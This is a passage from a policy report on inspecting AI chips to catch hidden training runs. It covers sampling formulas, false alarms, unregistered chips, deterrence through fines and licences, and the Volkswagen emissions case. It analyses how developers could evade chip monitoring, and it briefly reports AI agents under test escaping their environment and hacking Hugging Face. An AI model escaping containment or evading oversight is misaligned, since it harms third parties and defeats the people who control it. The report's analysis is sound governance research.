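In the second case, the regulator gains almost nothing after the first dozen inspections and would do better to add a different kind of test. It could send a few of the sampled chips to a laboratory for the X-rays and electrical tests mentioned earlier. If those tests detected 90% of altered chips, 12 would be enough for a 91% chance of success. It could also keep some tests secret, so the developer could not be sure its tampering would go undetected. Shavit suggests this for checks on training transcripts and notes that the IAEA does not disclose all its methods either.

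The regulator also needs a realistic value for q, and the only good way to get one is to test the inspectors. A separate team could tamper with some chips in several ways and mix them with intact ones, without telling the inspectors which were which. The regulator should record the results for each method separately, because an average of 30% could come from one method that inspectors always notice and two that they never notice, and a developer would choose one of those two.

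### Shavit's fuller formula

The simple formula requires a guess at how many chips the developer altered. Shavit instead works from the size of the run that the regulator wants to catch. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period, s, must be at least

s = [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT_m)))] × (T_m ÷ T).

| Term | Meaning | Value Shavit uses |
|---|---|---|
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
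| H | Size of run to catch, in operations | Varies |
| a | Operations each chip performs in a day | 8.64 × 10^19, or 10^15 a second |
| T | Length of the run | One year |
| C | Chips the developer owns | 100,000 in the figures below |
| f | Snapshots each chip takes in a day | 0.1 |
| T_m | Monitoring period | 30 days |

The smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time is H ÷ aT. Dividing this by C gives the share of the fleet involved, which was m/N in the simple formula. The chance of at least one snapshot in the monitoring period, 1 − e^(−fT_m), replaces q and is 95% with these values. The final factor, T_m ÷ T, spreads the inspections over the length of the run. With the running example's 20,000 chips and 145 days, the formula gives 11 inspections in total, or two or three a month.

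Shavit applied the formula to three well-known language models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's Chinchilla and PaLM, and to projections for larger ones. For a developer with 100,000 chips, the results were:

| Training run | Operations | H100s needed for one year | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 | 24,300 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 19 | 13,300 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 2,980 |
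| Projected model with 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 |
| Projected model with 1 trillion parameters | 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 |

The last run is slightly above the 10^26 threshold, and catching it takes about five chip inspections a month. Catching a run the size of GPT-3 takes about 2,000 a month, because only ten chips in the fleet need to take part. Shavit expects an inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so catching the larger run would take one inspector about three weeks a year, while catching the smaller one would take a team of 24 at a single company.

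Some of Shavit's assumptions are cautious. For example, the formula assumes that every chip runs at full capacity, which minimizes the number of chips the developer would have to hide. If chips ran at 40% of capacity, as in the running example, the largest run would need about 10,000 chips, and 23 inspections a year would be enough.

Other assumptions make the regulator's task look easier than it is. The formula assumes that finding a snapshot will reveal the run, although the problem of fake transcripts is unsolved. It also assumes that inspectors recognise all tampering. If the developer had altered the logging on all 4,030 chips and inspectors recognised 30% of the altered chips they examined, the regulator would need about 190 inspections instead of 60. With newer chips three times as fast as an H100, the developer could use a third as many, and the regulator would need about 180 inspections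 even if inspectors recognised every altered chip they examined.

The formula also treats each developer separately. Several firms could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, so that no single fleet contained many of the chips used. Shavit proposes sampling all firms' chips as if they belonged to one owner, which requires many more inspections. Catching any run of about 10^25 operations in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year, enough work for 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. According to figures cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the world's stock has since grown to 20.2 million AI chips. If those chips were equally fast, the number of inspectors needed would roughly double.

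### False alarms

An intact chip will sometimes look disturbed to an inspector, perhaps because heat has lifted the edge of a seal or a technician has scratched it. Suppose this happens with one intact chip in 1,000. If the developer in the running example is honest, its fleet holds about 100 intact chips that would look disturbed.

To see how much these matter, imagine that inspectors examine every chip and recognise 30% of the altered ones.

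| | 20,000 altered chips | 50 altered chips |
|---|---|---|
| Altered chips that inspectors recognise | 6,000 | 15 |
| Intact chips that look disturbed | 80 | 100 |
| Share of anomalies caused by tampering | 99% | 13% |

When 20,000 chips have been altered, almost all the anomalies inspectors find result from tampering, but when only 50 have been altered, about seven in eight are false alarms. Getting better at recognizing altered chips helps only a little, because even if inspectors identified all 50, two-thirds of the anomalies would still be false alarms.

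Fifty chips would take about 158 years to carry out the hidden run of 10^26 operations. In 145 days, though, they could perform 2.5 × 10^23 operations, most of what GPT-3 required. For runs of that size, the regulator would face false alarms as well as a shortage of inspectors. If one in 1,000 intact chips triggered a false alarm, the 24,300 inspections in Shavit's table would yield about 24 false alarms a year and, on average, just over two chips from the run.

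Large runs are much easier to deal with. In a sample of 38 chips, an honest firm has a 3.7% chance of at least one false alarm, so about one honest firm in 27 would come under suspicion at each inspection. The regulator could respond by drawing another 38 chips. Fewer than two honest firms in 1,000 would have an anomaly in both samples, compared with about 82% of firms that had altered a fifth of their chips. Plant inspectors have a similar choice to make. They set an "acceptance number", which is how many infested units a sample may contain before they act, and according to the IPPC many countries set it at zero for the most serious pests. A chip regulator could also set it at zero, provided that the first action was a second sample and not a fine. (Whether two anomalies would convince a court is a separate problem.)

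This works only if false alarms are rare and unrelated to one another. If one intact chip in 100 looked disturbed, 32% of honest firms would have an anomaly in the first sample, and only about two-thirds of those would have a clean second sample. A faulty batch of seals could also produce dozens of anomalies at one firm and none at another. The regulator should record which batch each seal came from and examine other seals from the same batch before it accuses anyone.

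In addition to sampling at random, a regulator can inspect chips that have gaps in their logs or have failed attestation, which may be a faster way to find tampering. But the IPPC points out that targeted samples do not support statistical conclusions about the rest of a shipment. If inspectors checked only suspicious chips, a developer could also avoid inspection of its altered chips by keeping their records in order. The regulator therefore needs some random inspections, even when it has evidence pointing to particular chips.

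### Chips missing from the register

Both formulas cover only the chips on the regulator's list. If the developer performs the hidden run on 20,000 chips that it never registered, all 100,000 registered chips can be unaltered. In that case m, the number of altered chips on the list, is zero, and no number of inspections will find the run. If only half of the 20,000 are unregistered, altered chips make up 10% of the list, and 11 perfect inspections have a 69% chance of finding at least one, compared with 91% if all 20,000 were registered.

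Better inspections therefore make unregistered chips more attractive to a firm that wants to cheat, so the regulator must put comparable effort into the register. Shavit proposes tracking each chip from the factory to its final owner, since only a few plants can make advanced chips. If a chip disappeared on the way, the last company to hold it would be responsible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this gives every company in the chain a reason to prevent diversion. It also argues that random audits of the register would probably be enough, because a data centre for frontier training needs so many chips.

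That may work for new chips, but many are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that much of the rest could also be traced, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, added up allegations of diverted or missing chips through the end of 2025 and reached a total equal to the computing power of almost 300,000 H100s. Most of these allegations have not been proved in court, and many concern smuggling to China, but the total is 15 times what the hidden run requires.

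Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that lost or stolen chips are difficult to find because from a distance they look like any other computers. But Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, mainly from their cooling equipment. By that measure, a site with 20,000 H100s would be visible. However, they do not think anyone could rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. The owner could also split the chips among several smaller buildings, though this would slow training somewhat.

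Nuclear inspectors have run into the same problem. Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA at first relied heavily on routine facility inspections, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. The agency later began to consider a much wider range of information about each country.

A domestic chip regulator can find undeclared chips more easily than an international agency can. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests requiring owners to report any cluster of more than 16 H100s, examining distributors' sales records and interviewing technicians who build data centres. It says, though, that secret projects on undeclared chips would remain a significant challenge. A domestic regulator can also examine a company's accounts, electricity bills and suppliers. To hide 20,000 unregistered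 chips, the company would have to keep the purchase out of its books and find about 20 megawatts of power, and everyone who sold, installed or maintained the equipment would be a potential witness.

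## What makes a penalty large enough to deter a profitable violation

Inspections deter a developer only if it expects to lose more from being caught than to gain by tampering. Economists' standard way of comparing the two comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), in which a would-be offender weighs the gain from an offence against the punishment and the chance of receiving it. The theory suits companies at least as well as individuals, because companies often put figures on a risk before they take it.

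### The deterrence condition

Suppose tampering would bring a developer a gain of B and cost it c to carry out. The regulator catches and punishes the firm with probability p. The firm then pays a fine, F, and suffers other losses, L, such as cancelled contracts. On average, tampering leaves it with B − c − p(F + L). A firm that cares only about this average will comply if the result is zero or less, which means that

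B ≤ c + p(F + L).

For the developer in the running example, assume that B is $1 billion. Nobody has published an estimate of what a hidden training run is worth, so this figure is only an illustration, but it isn't unreasonably high. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, or roughly $1 billion a week.

Tamper resistance raises c, and tamper evidence raises p. Each can partly replace the other. If the fine is $1.5 billion and there are no other losses, the chance of punishment has to be at least:

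| Cost of tampering | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% |
| $100 million | 60% |
| $400 million | 40% |
| $1 billion | None |

With the defences described so far, the cost of tampering is close to the figure in the top row. Opening and altering 20,000 chips takes 40,000 hours, which costs $4 million at $100 an hour, and equipment for stealing keys adds at most $2.5 million. Together, these costs lower the chance of punishment needed to deter tampering from 66.7% to 66.2%.

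Without inspections, tampering would have to cost $50,000 a chip to deter the firm. Few firms would pay that if they could buy other chips and not register them. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 20,000 unregistered chips would cost $600 million, and the firm could sell them afterwards. Making registered chips harder to alter therefore stops helping once altering a chip costs more than replacing it. Even if the firm lost the whole $600 million, the regulator would still need a 27% chance of catching and punishing the firm to deter it.

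Tamper resistance also takes much longer to put in place than a legislature needs to raise a fine. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected ones in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work.

Becker pointed out that raising a fine is cheaper than catching more offenders. In theory, a 1% chance of a $100 billion fine deters as much as a certain fine of $1 billion, but hardly any developer could pay $100 billion and few courts would impose it. Becker also showed that people who enjoy risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to a proportionate increase in its size, and some founders of AI companies may enjoy risk.

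### From a broken seal to a punishment

The 90% chance of detection in some of the earlier examples is not p, because a regulator can find an altered chip and still lose the case. To get p, multiply three probabilities:

- that inspectors visit while the traces are still there;
- that they recognise tampering on at least one chip if they visit;
- that the regulator proves the violation and the penalty survives in court.

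If discovery requires both of two steps to succeed, and their chances of success are 95% for the first and 90% for the second once the first has succeeded, the chance of discovery is about 86%. The fine needed to deter a $1 billion gain then depends heavily on what the regulator can prove.

| Chance of proof after discovery | Overall chance of punishment | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86% | $1.17 billion |
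| 80% | 68% | $1.46 billion |
| 60% | 51% | $1.95 billion |
| 40% | 34% | $2.92 billion |

Proof is where tamper evidence is weakest, because the firm can offer an innocent explanation for a broken seal.

Legislators can make violations easier to prove by shifting some of the burden of proof to the developer. California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, does this for employees who claim that a developer punished them for reporting a danger. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. A tampering law could similarly require the developer to prove an innocent cause once the regulator had shown that several enclosures were open and that no repair record explained why.

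A heavier penalty can deter less if it requires stronger proof. In a civil case, the regulator usually has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true, while a criminal case requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose a criminal charge doubled the penalty from $1.5 billion to $3 billion but cut the chance of proof from 80% to 30%. The expected penalty would fall from $1.03 billion to $770 million, which would no longer deter the firm.

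### The fines developers face in late 2026

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report certain serious incidents, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments cut this maximum from $10 million.

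New York's counterpart is not yet in force. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists an effective date of 1 January 2027. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

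The European Union's AI Act sets a much higher limit. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's timetable gave the Commission this power from August 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines available from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
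| Maximum | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Developers that can be fined | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Providers of general-purpose models |
| Duty to report training compute | No | No | Yes |

The last row matters most for chips that keep records. Both American laws use 10^26 operations to decide which developers they cover, but neither requires a developer to tell the state how much computing it used. The developer in the example could do its hidden run without breaking either law, as long as it kept the model to itself and met its other duties. It would have to publish a report only when it released the model.

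Tampering with chip logs might still break SB 53 indirectly. A developer that fails to follow its own safety framework can be liable for a penalty, so tampering would count if the developer had promised accurate logs in that framework. But the developer writes the framework and can drop the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law also exempts misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, which would help a firm that blamed an unknown firmware flaw.

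Another gap is that the penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with little revenue could raise several billion dollars, train a model above the threshold and fail to file the reports it owes the state, yet face no fine under these provisions.

Both states have left some room to change this. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, with a preference for definitions that outsiders can verify. Chip records could provide that verification. The RAISE Act allows its new supervisory office to consider further reporting requirements, which might include training compute.

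European rules require a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, 10^25 operations, and to state in its technical documentation how much computing the training used. Supplying incorrect information in response to a formal request is itself a ground for a fine. But these duties mainly concern models that developers place on the European market, and it is less clear how they would apply to a model that a firm trained secretly and never released.

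The American fines may not last in their present form. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law, but Congress could override all three laws, and SB 53 expressly yields to federal law. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a proposal in the House of Representatives to override state laws. A Senate draft would also displace state AI laws, but it would let the federal government stop the release of a dangerous model, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) described the federal government as still grappling with these questions.

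### Alleged breaches and the first lawsuits

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be particularly embarrassing because the law requires so little of developers, who choose their own safety plan and then have to follow it and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

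A more serious test of SB 53 came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law did not cover the incident, according to Pho (2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definition of a reportable loss of control requires death or bodily injury, and its other categories of reportable incidents are also narrow.

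California sued OpenAI in November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

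At $2,500 each, it would take 400,000 violations to reach $1 billion, so the total fine depends heavily on what counts as one violation. If a court applied this rate to the running example and treated the developer's false report as a single violation, the fine would be $2,500. Counting each of the 20,000 altered chips would make it $50 million, and counting each of the 290,000 false snapshots would make it $725 million. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, 20,000 violations would come to $20 billion. A law against tampering should therefore state that each altered chip is a separate violation, which could matter more than the amount of the fine per violation.

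If accurate, the complaint also gives some idea of how much a regulator learns by demanding answers. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27. But investigators can only ask about what a company has recorded, and a developer hiding a training run would try to keep it out of the records.

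Private groups have also sued developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other non-profits joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX and seeks court orders to change their conduct, not fines. Such a suit can add to a developer's losses, but private plaintiffs cannot collect the penalties in SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

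### Setting a fine against a gain of $1 billion

A $1 million fine cannot deter a $1 billion gain even if the regulator is certain to catch the firm and win. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. The higher maximum of $10 million that California's legislators removed would also have been too small.

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes SB 1047's penalties as up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The hidden run uses about 70 million chip-hours. If a chip-hour costs $2, the computing costs $139 million, so the maximum penalty would be $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for a later one. Both are far too low to deter a violation when the run is worth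 seven times what it cost.

Fines based on turnover come closer. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion. If tampering costs almost nothing and the firm has no other losses to fear, the fine deters it only when

p ≥ 1 ÷ 1.5 = 67%.

The earlier figures for visits, recognition and proof gave a combined probability of 68% when proof was 80% likely, so the European maximum penalty would be just large enough to deter the violation. A slightly worse inspection programme or a slightly weaker court case would make it too small.

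The actual fine could also be smaller, because three per cent is a ceiling and the Commission has to consider how serious the infringement was and keep the fine proportionate. The ceiling is based on turnover from the preceding financial year, not annualised revenue, which projects recent months over a full year. A company whose annualised revenue had just reached $50 billion, double its turnover the year before, would face a maximum of $750 million, which could not deter it even if punishment were certain.

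| Maximum fine | Chance of punishment needed to deter a $1 billion gain |
|---|---|
| $1 million | Cannot deter |
| $42 million | Cannot deter |
| $750 million | Cannot deter |
| $1.5 billion (3% of $50 billion) | 67% |
| $3.5 billion (7%) | 29% |
| $5 billion (10%) | 20% |

The larger percentages have precedents in European law. The AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of turnover for prohibited uses of AI, and the Commission can fine companies up to 10% for breaking competition law.

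Making the firm surrender its profits, as California has asked a court to do, is not enough by itself to deter tampering. If the firm gains $1 billion by tampering and has an even chance of escaping punishment, it still earns $500 million on average. At those odds, deterrence would also require a fine of at least $1 billion.

### Losing the licence, the model or one's liberty

A licence that the regulator can suspend would be a much stronger threat than most fines. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue brings in about $137 million a day, so an 11-day shutdown would cost it as much revenue as the maximum European fine. The loss of profit would be smaller, since the company would save some running costs. But a shutdown would also hurt innocent customers. If hospitals and government departments relied on the developer's models, the developer would know that the regulator might hesitate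 to suspend its licence, which would weaken the threat.

Neither American law creates such a licence. The RAISE Act comes closest, because it bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but not its training runs. The penalty for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day, or $145,000 over the entire hidden run.

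Unlike a fine, forced deletion removes the gain itself. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models it had built with users' photographs. If a similar order wiped out 80% of the hidden run's value, the company caught tampering would lose $800 million on top of the $1.5 billion fine. The chance of punishment needed to deter it would then fall from 67% to 43%.

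The remaining 20% accounts for what a court order cannot undo. By the time a court rules, the company may have sold access to the model for a year and used it to train other models. Its engineers will also remember what they learned. A regulator would have to check that no copies survived, which is difficult because a model fits on a few ordinary disks.

Fines also do little to deter executives who do not pay them. An executive might own 0.1% of the company and be due a $20 million bonus if its new model beats rival models. A $1.5 billion fine would reduce the value of the executive's shares by about $1.5 million, so the executive could gain by tampering even when the company is likely to lose money.

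Personal liability closes this gap, and the threat of prison does so most effectively because a company can't compensate an executive for it in the way it can reimburse a fine. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American chief executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report faces up to 20 years in prison. A chief executive who had to sign the company's declaration of its training runs under the same threat would have a strong reason to ask the engineers whether it was true. SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide only for civil penalties against the developer. Other laws can reach individuals, at least in principle. PPC Land (2026) reported in June that Florida's suit against OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

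### Employees who might report it

A whistleblower can raise every part of p by telling inspectors when to visit and which chips to examine, and by testifying about who ordered the violation, which a broken seal cannot show.

The number of people in the scheme makes a large difference. If each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of n people does so is

1 − 0.99^n.

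If each person involved had an independent 1% chance of reporting the violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 10% for a firmware attack carried out by ten engineers. It would be 92% if 250 people spent a month opening and altering 20,000 chips by hand. Tamper resistance that makes a software attack impossible without such manual work therefore raises the chance of punishment as well as the cost of the violation. The real figures would differ because colleagues influence one another and the firm would choose the people least likely to talk.

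SB 53's whistleblower protections fit this case poorly. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would probably exclude a technician who opens servers. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments removed contractors, who might do much of that work. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also reports that late changes narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. But an employee who reports a hidden run may be unable to cite a violation of SB 53, since the run itself does not break that law.

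The law offers no reward for reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. On a $1.5 billion fine, that would be $150 million to $450 million, enough to compensate someone for never working in the industry again. On a $1 million fine, 30% would be $300,000, less than many AI engineers earn in a year. Large rewards would also make it harder for the firm's managers to trust one another, which could stop a scheme before it began. In court, however, the firm's lawyers would argue that a witness who stands to collect millions has a reason to exaggerate, so chip logs and seals would be valuable as independent support for the testimony.

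### When firms are harder to deter

The condition assumes the firm pays the fine on the day it tampers. But inspections, lawsuits and appeals take years, while a lead over competitors is useful immediately. If the firm discounts future money at 10% a year, a $1.5 billion fine paid four years later is worth about $1.02 billion today, so the chance of punishment needed to deter the firm rises from 67% to 98%. If the firm is desperate for cash and discounts at 20% a year, the same fine is worth $723 million today and can't deter it even if punishment is certain. Courts can offset some of this loss in value by adding interest.

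A firm also cannot lose more than it has. A $3 billion fine would deter a start-up with $300 million in assets no more than a $300 million fine would, because either would bankrupt it. If the hidden run might bring in $1 billion, the start-up may take the risk. Regulators in other industries deal with this by requiring companies to post a bond or buy insurance before they begin. For AI developers, a bond would have to be large to make a difference, and it would burden small companies more than their richest rivals.

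A race for market leadership is a more serious difficulty because it increases the gain from cheating. If the developer believes that the first company to build a certain model will dominate the market for years, it might put the gain at $10 billion. The European maximum of $1.5 billion would then be too small to deter it, and even if punishment were certain, the fine would have to be 20% of its revenue. Fear of rivals can also increase the gain, since a firm that suspects its competitors of hiding training runs may tamper to avoid falling behind, even if it would prefer that everyone obeyed the rule. Credible inspections of every developer could reduce that fear and so lower the gain. The condition omits this benefit because it treats B as fixed. Some executives may also expect their company to become so powerful that no government could collect the fine, and there are some harms that no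 fine could undo.

### When firms comply anyway

Companies often obey rules even when they could expect to profit from breaking them. California's legislature observed in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily, with no threat of a fine. This is only weak evidence of how they would behave with $1 billion at stake, because publishing a framework costs little and can be good publicity. The legislature also found that not all of the developers reported consistently or in enough detail.

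Damage to a firm's reputation can make L larger than F. For a company worth $500 billion, a 1% fall in value is $5 billion. If the firm expected to lose that much on top of the $1.5 billion fine, a 15% chance of punishment would be enough to deter it. The reputational loss depends on the type of misconduct. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimated that American companies caught misreporting their finances lost more than seven times as much from reputational damage as from legal penalties. For environmental violations, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that the fall in a company's value was about the same size as its legal penalties, which suggests little reputational loss.

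One explanation is that false accounts injure the investors and trading partners a company depends on, whereas pollution mostly injures other people. A hidden training run looks more like pollution in this respect. Customers might not care how many operations went into a model as long as it worked well. They would care more if the developer had marketed itself as honest about safety, or if they used its products for work that a government might scrutinize. A regulator shouldn't assume that bad publicity will make up for a fine that is too small.

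Divided loyalties and habit also favour compliance. Not everyone in a company shares in its profits. Lawyers can lose the right to practise, engineers may have joined because they worry about the technology, and a compliance department has little reason to exist if nobody follows the rules. Most firms also never calculate whether to break a given rule, because their procedures assume they will follow it. Tampering with 20,000 chips would require managers to keep overriding those procedures for five months. These protections are weakest in a new company with few procedures, or in one whose sceptical employees have left.

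### What studies of companies have found

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies of how laws, penalties and other regulatory actions affect corporate offending. It found little consistent evidence that new laws or punitive sanctions worked on their own. Combinations of measures did better, and regular inspections combined with industry education and cooperation looked particularly promising. The review also warned that many of the studies had weak designs and that researchers defined corporate crime in different ways.

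The deterrence condition predicts this result if most penalties are small and firms rarely expect to receive them. A $1 million fine should have no visible effect on a firm that stands to gain $1 billion from a violation. It is hard to tell from the review whether companies ignored penalties or considered them and found them too small, but the review does give regulators good reason not to rely on a large fine alone. Few of the offences in these studies offered a gain close to that from a leading AI model, so the results may also be a poor guide to how the largest developers would respond.

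Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued in *Responsive Regulation* that regulators should start with persuasion and, if a firm keeps resisting, move up to warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties and finally the suspension or loss of its licence. Most cases should end with persuasion or a warning. Starting this way avoids the resentment that firms willing to comply would feel if they were treated as criminals, while firms that weigh the gains from a violation against the penalty know that harsher sanctions will follow if they resist. The regulator has to be willing and able to use the severest sanction, or the milder ones lose much of their force.

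Applied to AI chips, this approach would start with the regulator asking the developer to explain a gap in a log or a seal that looks disturbed. If the explanation were poor, the regulator could order more frequent inspections at the developer's expense, and then impose fines that grew with each unexplained chip. An honest developer with a faulty batch of seals would never get past the first step. Under the RAISE Act, however, escalation only raises the maximum penalty from $1 million to $3 million, or 0.3% of the gain in the example.

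Gradual escalation works less well when a firm needs to break the rules only once. A warning is still some use when a power station exceeds its monthly emissions limit, because the station can do better the next month, but a developer that completes a hidden training run may have everything it wanted before the regulator sends a first warning. The regulator can respond gradually to gaps in logs and late repair records, but it should go straight to the heaviest penalties once it can prove that a firm deliberately altered thousands of chips.

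## What happened when other regulated firms tampered with monitors

No government yet relies on records kept by AI chips, so there are no cases of developers falsifying them. Carmakers, coal mine operators and trucking companies have been subject to comparable monitors for decades, and many cheated even though they had assets, licences and managers to lose.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators used to measure a new car's exhaust only in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers at a fixed schedule of speeds. Software in Volkswagen's diesel engines detected the test from clues such as a nearly motionless steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen could therefore sell diesel cars in the United States without paying for exhaust treatment that met the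 limit in ordinary driving. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company sold about 590,000 such cars there. The worldwide total was about 11 million.

The first of these cars reached American buyers in 2008. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars driven on ordinary roads, using portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. The results came out in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update, but regulators found emissions still too high when they retested the cars. The company confessed in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models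 for sale.

The cheating therefore went undetected for about six years after the cars went on sale, and Volkswagen denied it for 16 months after the road tests exposed it. The company stopped denying it because it was threatened with a halt to sales, which is similar to suspending a developer's licence.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in the United States. The Department of Justice put the criminal penalty at $2.8 billion and the civil penalties at $1.5 billion. The company had already agreed to a $15.3 billion settlement to buy back or repair cars, according to ABA Journal's *Volkswagen agrees to pay $4.3B in penalties in emissions scandal*. The penalties and settlement total about $33,000 for each affected car in the United States. EHN's *Volkswagen executives convicted in emissions fraud as fallout from diesel scandal continues* puts the total cost of the scandal at $30 billion.

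Under the deterrence condition, a 9% chance of losing $33,000 a car should have deterred Volkswagen even if cheating had earned it $3,000 a car. Either the managers thought discovery was less likely than that, or they didn't foresee how large the penalty would be. A large penalty deters firms only if they expect it, so a chip regulator would have to publish the penalty in advance and make its inspections visible.

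Punishing individuals took much longer. American courts sent two employees to prison in 2017, one for 40 months and the other for seven years. In Germany, Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reported that Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, received four and a half years and another former engineer two years and seven months. According to the broadcaster DW, the other two defendants received suspended sentences after a trial of almost four years.

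Rupert Stadler, former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, agreed in 2021 to settle the company's claims against him. MOZ's *Dieselskandal* (2026) reports that he was to pay €4.1 million of the roughly €300 million in damage attributed to him, or about 1.4%. A court in Celle has since ruled the settlement invalid, according to ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026). Brahmann's *VW-Dieselskandal* (2026) reported in November 2026, eleven years after the confession, on a new attempt to hold another fraud trial.

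In 2015, American regulators told carmakers that they would add tests that the companies could not prepare their cars' software for. The European Union was already developing a road test, which it made compulsory for new models from September 2017.

Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen as one of the larger known examples of the kind of deception they fear from domestic AI developers. They note that dozens of employees took part, which fits poorly with their expectation that a firm would confine such a scheme to a few trusted people. Biesecker, Krisher and Durbin report in *VW pleads guilty in emissions scandal; 6 employees indicted* that prosecutors believed at least 40 employees had helped destroy evidence. If each of 40 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting the scheme, there would be only a 33% chance that anyone reported it. One employee disobeyed instructions and told Californian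 officials the truth in August 2015, but the officials had already been asking questions for more than a year.

The case is a poor test of seals because Volkswagen installed its own cheating software at the factory and could change it later through ordinary software updates. Nobody had to break into the engine computer, so a seal on it would have stayed intact. The nearest equivalent is an AI developer that designs its own chips and signs its own firmware.

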